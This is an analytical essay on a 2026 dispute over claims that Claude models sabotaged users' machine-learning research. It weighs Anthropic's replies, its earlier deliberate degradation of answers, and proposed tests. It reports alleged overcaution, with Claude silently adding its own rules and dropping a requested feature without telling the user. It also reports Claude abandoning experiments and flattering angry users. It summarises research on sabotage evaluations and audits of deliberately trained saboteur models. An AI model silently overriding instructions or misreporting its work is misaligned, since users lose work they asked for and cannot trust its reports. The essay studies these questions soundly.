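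Willison welcomed the visible notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restriction altogether. The apology also didn't change the fact that Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance. In its April postmortem on Claude Code, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models," but less than seven weeks later it intentionally degraded some of Fable 5's answers.

### A summer complaint about preaching

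Some complaints about Claude that year did not involve research. In July, Grush complained in *I used to love Claude* (2026) that the newer models had become preachy and suspicious. Claude refused to help with a short story in which aliens produce documents that cast doubt on religious claims, then wrote it without objection when Grush repeated the prompts in a new conversation.

Grush guessed from the timing that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government, which had called Fable 5 a security risk. The article includes no response from the company. In its reader poll, 36% of 168 respondents agreed that Claude had become much too preachy, and 39% reported no problems. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll mostly shows that people's experiences differed.

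### "They'll try to sabotage the work at every stage"

The November dispute began on the 24th, when Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of MagicPath, who had once worked for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage." He meant machine-learning research, and said he had built a tool called "DoNotSabotage" that passed such work to OpenAI's or Google's models. The post got nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

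Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He added that Anthropic had limited some research skills when it trained Claude Fable 5.2, the newest version. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that many Reddit users nevertheless described similar experiences and tended to see them as anticompetitive.

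On November 27 a developer who posts as Astropulse published the comparison that spread furthest. He had used Claude to train one image model on his work and Google's Gemini Neon to train another, and he showed their results side by side. Claude's model had trained for 24,000 steps and Neon's for only 4,000. He then had Neon audit his other projects. He said it found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and that removing Claude's changes made one program run 1.6 times faster.

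Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, said Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. Some people found his product more alarming than Claude's behavior. If his account is accurate, though, Claude agreed to add a feature, removed it because of a rule it had made for itself, and didn't tell him.

Later on November 27, Arbus published a longer reply. He wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and called the June limits a mistake. He said some reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), he also said that this behavior occurred outside machine learning and with Opus 5.5, which had not received Fable 5.2's training changes. He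 asked affected users to send their session IDs so Anthropic could investigate.

A detailed reply appeared three days after Schirano's post, much faster than Anthropic's responses to the complaints about Claude Code. But the reply came from one employee's account, and the company published no formal statement with it.

### Three different limits

Part of the confusion came from screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card, which people shared in November as though it described current models. In *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, Faisal (2026) called one such excerpt unverified. It appears to have been genuine but five months out of date, and Anthropic had changed its rules twice by then.

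| | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the apology | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic did | Weakened answers to flagged requests | Sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 | Limited some skills in training, and sent a few topics to Opus 5 |
| Where it said so | System card | Public statements | Launch announcement and system card |
| What the user saw | Nothing | A notice each time | Nothing for the training limit, a notice for the switch |

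Anthropic disclosed the newest limit far more clearly than the one in June. In the launch announcement, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), it said that Fable 5.2 performed only about as well as Opus 5.5 in the areas that could most directly speed up AI development, and that it had not limited ordinary machine-learning research and programming.

But users aren't told when a limit built into training affects an answer. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the limit caused it, and may not know whether a project falls inside the restricted area. KIberblick makes a similar point and adds that Anthropic can't rule out effects on work that users consider ordinary machine learning. Some Claude users may therefore have run into a deliberate limit even if Anthropic's denial is true.

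### What the comparisons can show

Astropulse's comparison is decent evidence that his project went better with Neon, but little evidence of why. Two training runs can differ in data, settings, instructions and luck, and one bad early choice can spoil all 24,000 steps. The number of steps isn't a fair measure of effort either, because one step can process many more images in one run than in another.

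The speed gain shows that Claude's code was inefficient, but not whether the cause was sabotage or clumsy programming. Neon was also poorly placed to judge intent, because it had only the code to go on. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* found that neither leading models nor people working with them could reliably detect deliberate sabotage in research code.

Schirano reported that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when confronted, which falls short of admitting sabotage. Even a fuller admission would prove little, because, as Breunig notes, a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even when it has made a good decision. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be annoyed after a model has done excellent work.

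Ordinary errors could explain much of what people saw. In Breunig's experiments, Claude took offhand remarks as instructions and silently changed several variables before the next run, so he had to find and undo the changes. He had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT models, with GLM, a rival model, and even with models that had their safeguards removed. Telling Claude to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests a cause that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

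Claude may also give up on a task. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, so a user who came back hours later to an unfinished project might well have run into this problem.

Some complaints were about disclosed restrictions. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, said Claude had interrupted his set theory research, and he called its behavior "terrible". He later clarified that he was criticizing Anthropic's measures against distillation.

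Kozloski's case is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Arbus's explanation covers why Claude might refuse an instruction, but not why it would fail to report that it hadn't followed it. Both sides could be right, because Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean something it had trained Claude to do, while a user whose instructions disappear from a project may use the word for the result. Anthropic would have answered more of the complaint if it had said how often Claude drops an instruction without telling the user.

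### From June to November

Breunig thought that people working at the forefront of AI had little trust in Anthropic, largely because of the June limits. This is one informed observer's impression, since nobody surveyed them before and after June, but it is believable. After June, people who accused Anthropic of deliberately giving researchers worse answers and hiding it could quote the company's own system card as evidence that it would do such a thing, which they previously had to assume.

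The events of June should make a new accusation more believable, but they don't by themselves make it likely. Suppose one user thinks there is a 1% chance that Anthropic is secretly spoiling their work, and another, remembering June, thinks there is a 10% chance. Each then has a training run fail. If, purely for illustration, sabotage would ruin a run 90% of the time and ordinary mistakes would ruin one 30% of the time, the first user should now put the chance of sabotage at about 3% and the second at 25%. The second user has more reason to be suspicious, but should still think an ordinary mistake is three times as likely as sabotage. Stories on social media are weaker evidence than a user's own failed run, because people whose runs went well rarely post about them.

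The June episode also differs from what people alleged in November. Anthropic described the hidden limits in a public document before anyone detected them, but for the November accusations to be true, it must have hidden the practice entirely and then lied about it. The June limits applied to the development of leading language models, which doesn't include a hobbyist's image generator or a dating app. Anthropic had also since written in the Opus 5.5 system card that its blocking safeguards "do not covertly change model responses". Breaking that promise just after selling shares to the public would have been far riskier than what it did in June.

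None of this rules out a covert limit, but it means the events of June are better evidence of what Anthropic was once willing to do than of what happened to Astropulse's code.

### What could settle it

Neither side produced decisive evidence in November. Breunig had seen screenshots and secondhand claims but no full session records or repeatable experiments. KIberblick had found no independent, reproducible investigation as of November 28, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

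The UK AI Security Institute has tested Claude for a different kind of sabotage, in which a model undermines work for reasons of its own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute put models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they undermined safety research. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that the institute found no unprompted sabotage in four Claude models. All four were older than Fable 5, and the projects in dispute were not safety research.

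Anthropic has also tested whether its own checks would detect a model trained to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three such models. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the three models had not been trained to hide the sabotage, and an internal audit doesn't protect against a limit that the company itself has chosen to add.

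A group of users could test for sabotage without Anthropic's help by giving Claude the same programming problem many times, presenting it as part of an AI project in half the runs and as something else in the other half. Judges who didn't know which runs were which could then count the harmful changes that Claude had failed to report. If such changes occurred in 20% of the AI runs and 10% of the others, the group would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Astropulse had compared only one of each.

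Such a test would have to exclude the areas where Anthropic has admitted limiting Fable 5.2, since a decline in those areas would only confirm the announcement. A decline in ordinary machine-learning work would contradict what the company has said, but the test couldn't show whether Anthropic had intended the decline.

Anthropic could settle individual cases by publishing, with the user's permission, the disputed session and a log of which model answered each message and whether any safeguard intervened. This would quickly reveal misunderstandings, such as when a user hadn't noticed a switch to an older model. It would be less convincing as a defense, because the company would choose what to release from records only it can see.

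An outside auditor with access to those records could check the denial more thoroughly. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, set a precedent when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage on its own. METR saw evidence that Anthropic had not made public and assessed whether the company's redactions were reasonable. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but called several supporting claims weak.

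To check the November accusations, an auditor would need to inspect the software that handles live requests and the training rewards for research tasks, and to choose the sessions itself. It could still miss anything Anthropic withheld. Astropulse said he would stop using the company's models "until this is provably resolved", and this kind of audit is probably the closest he could get to proof.
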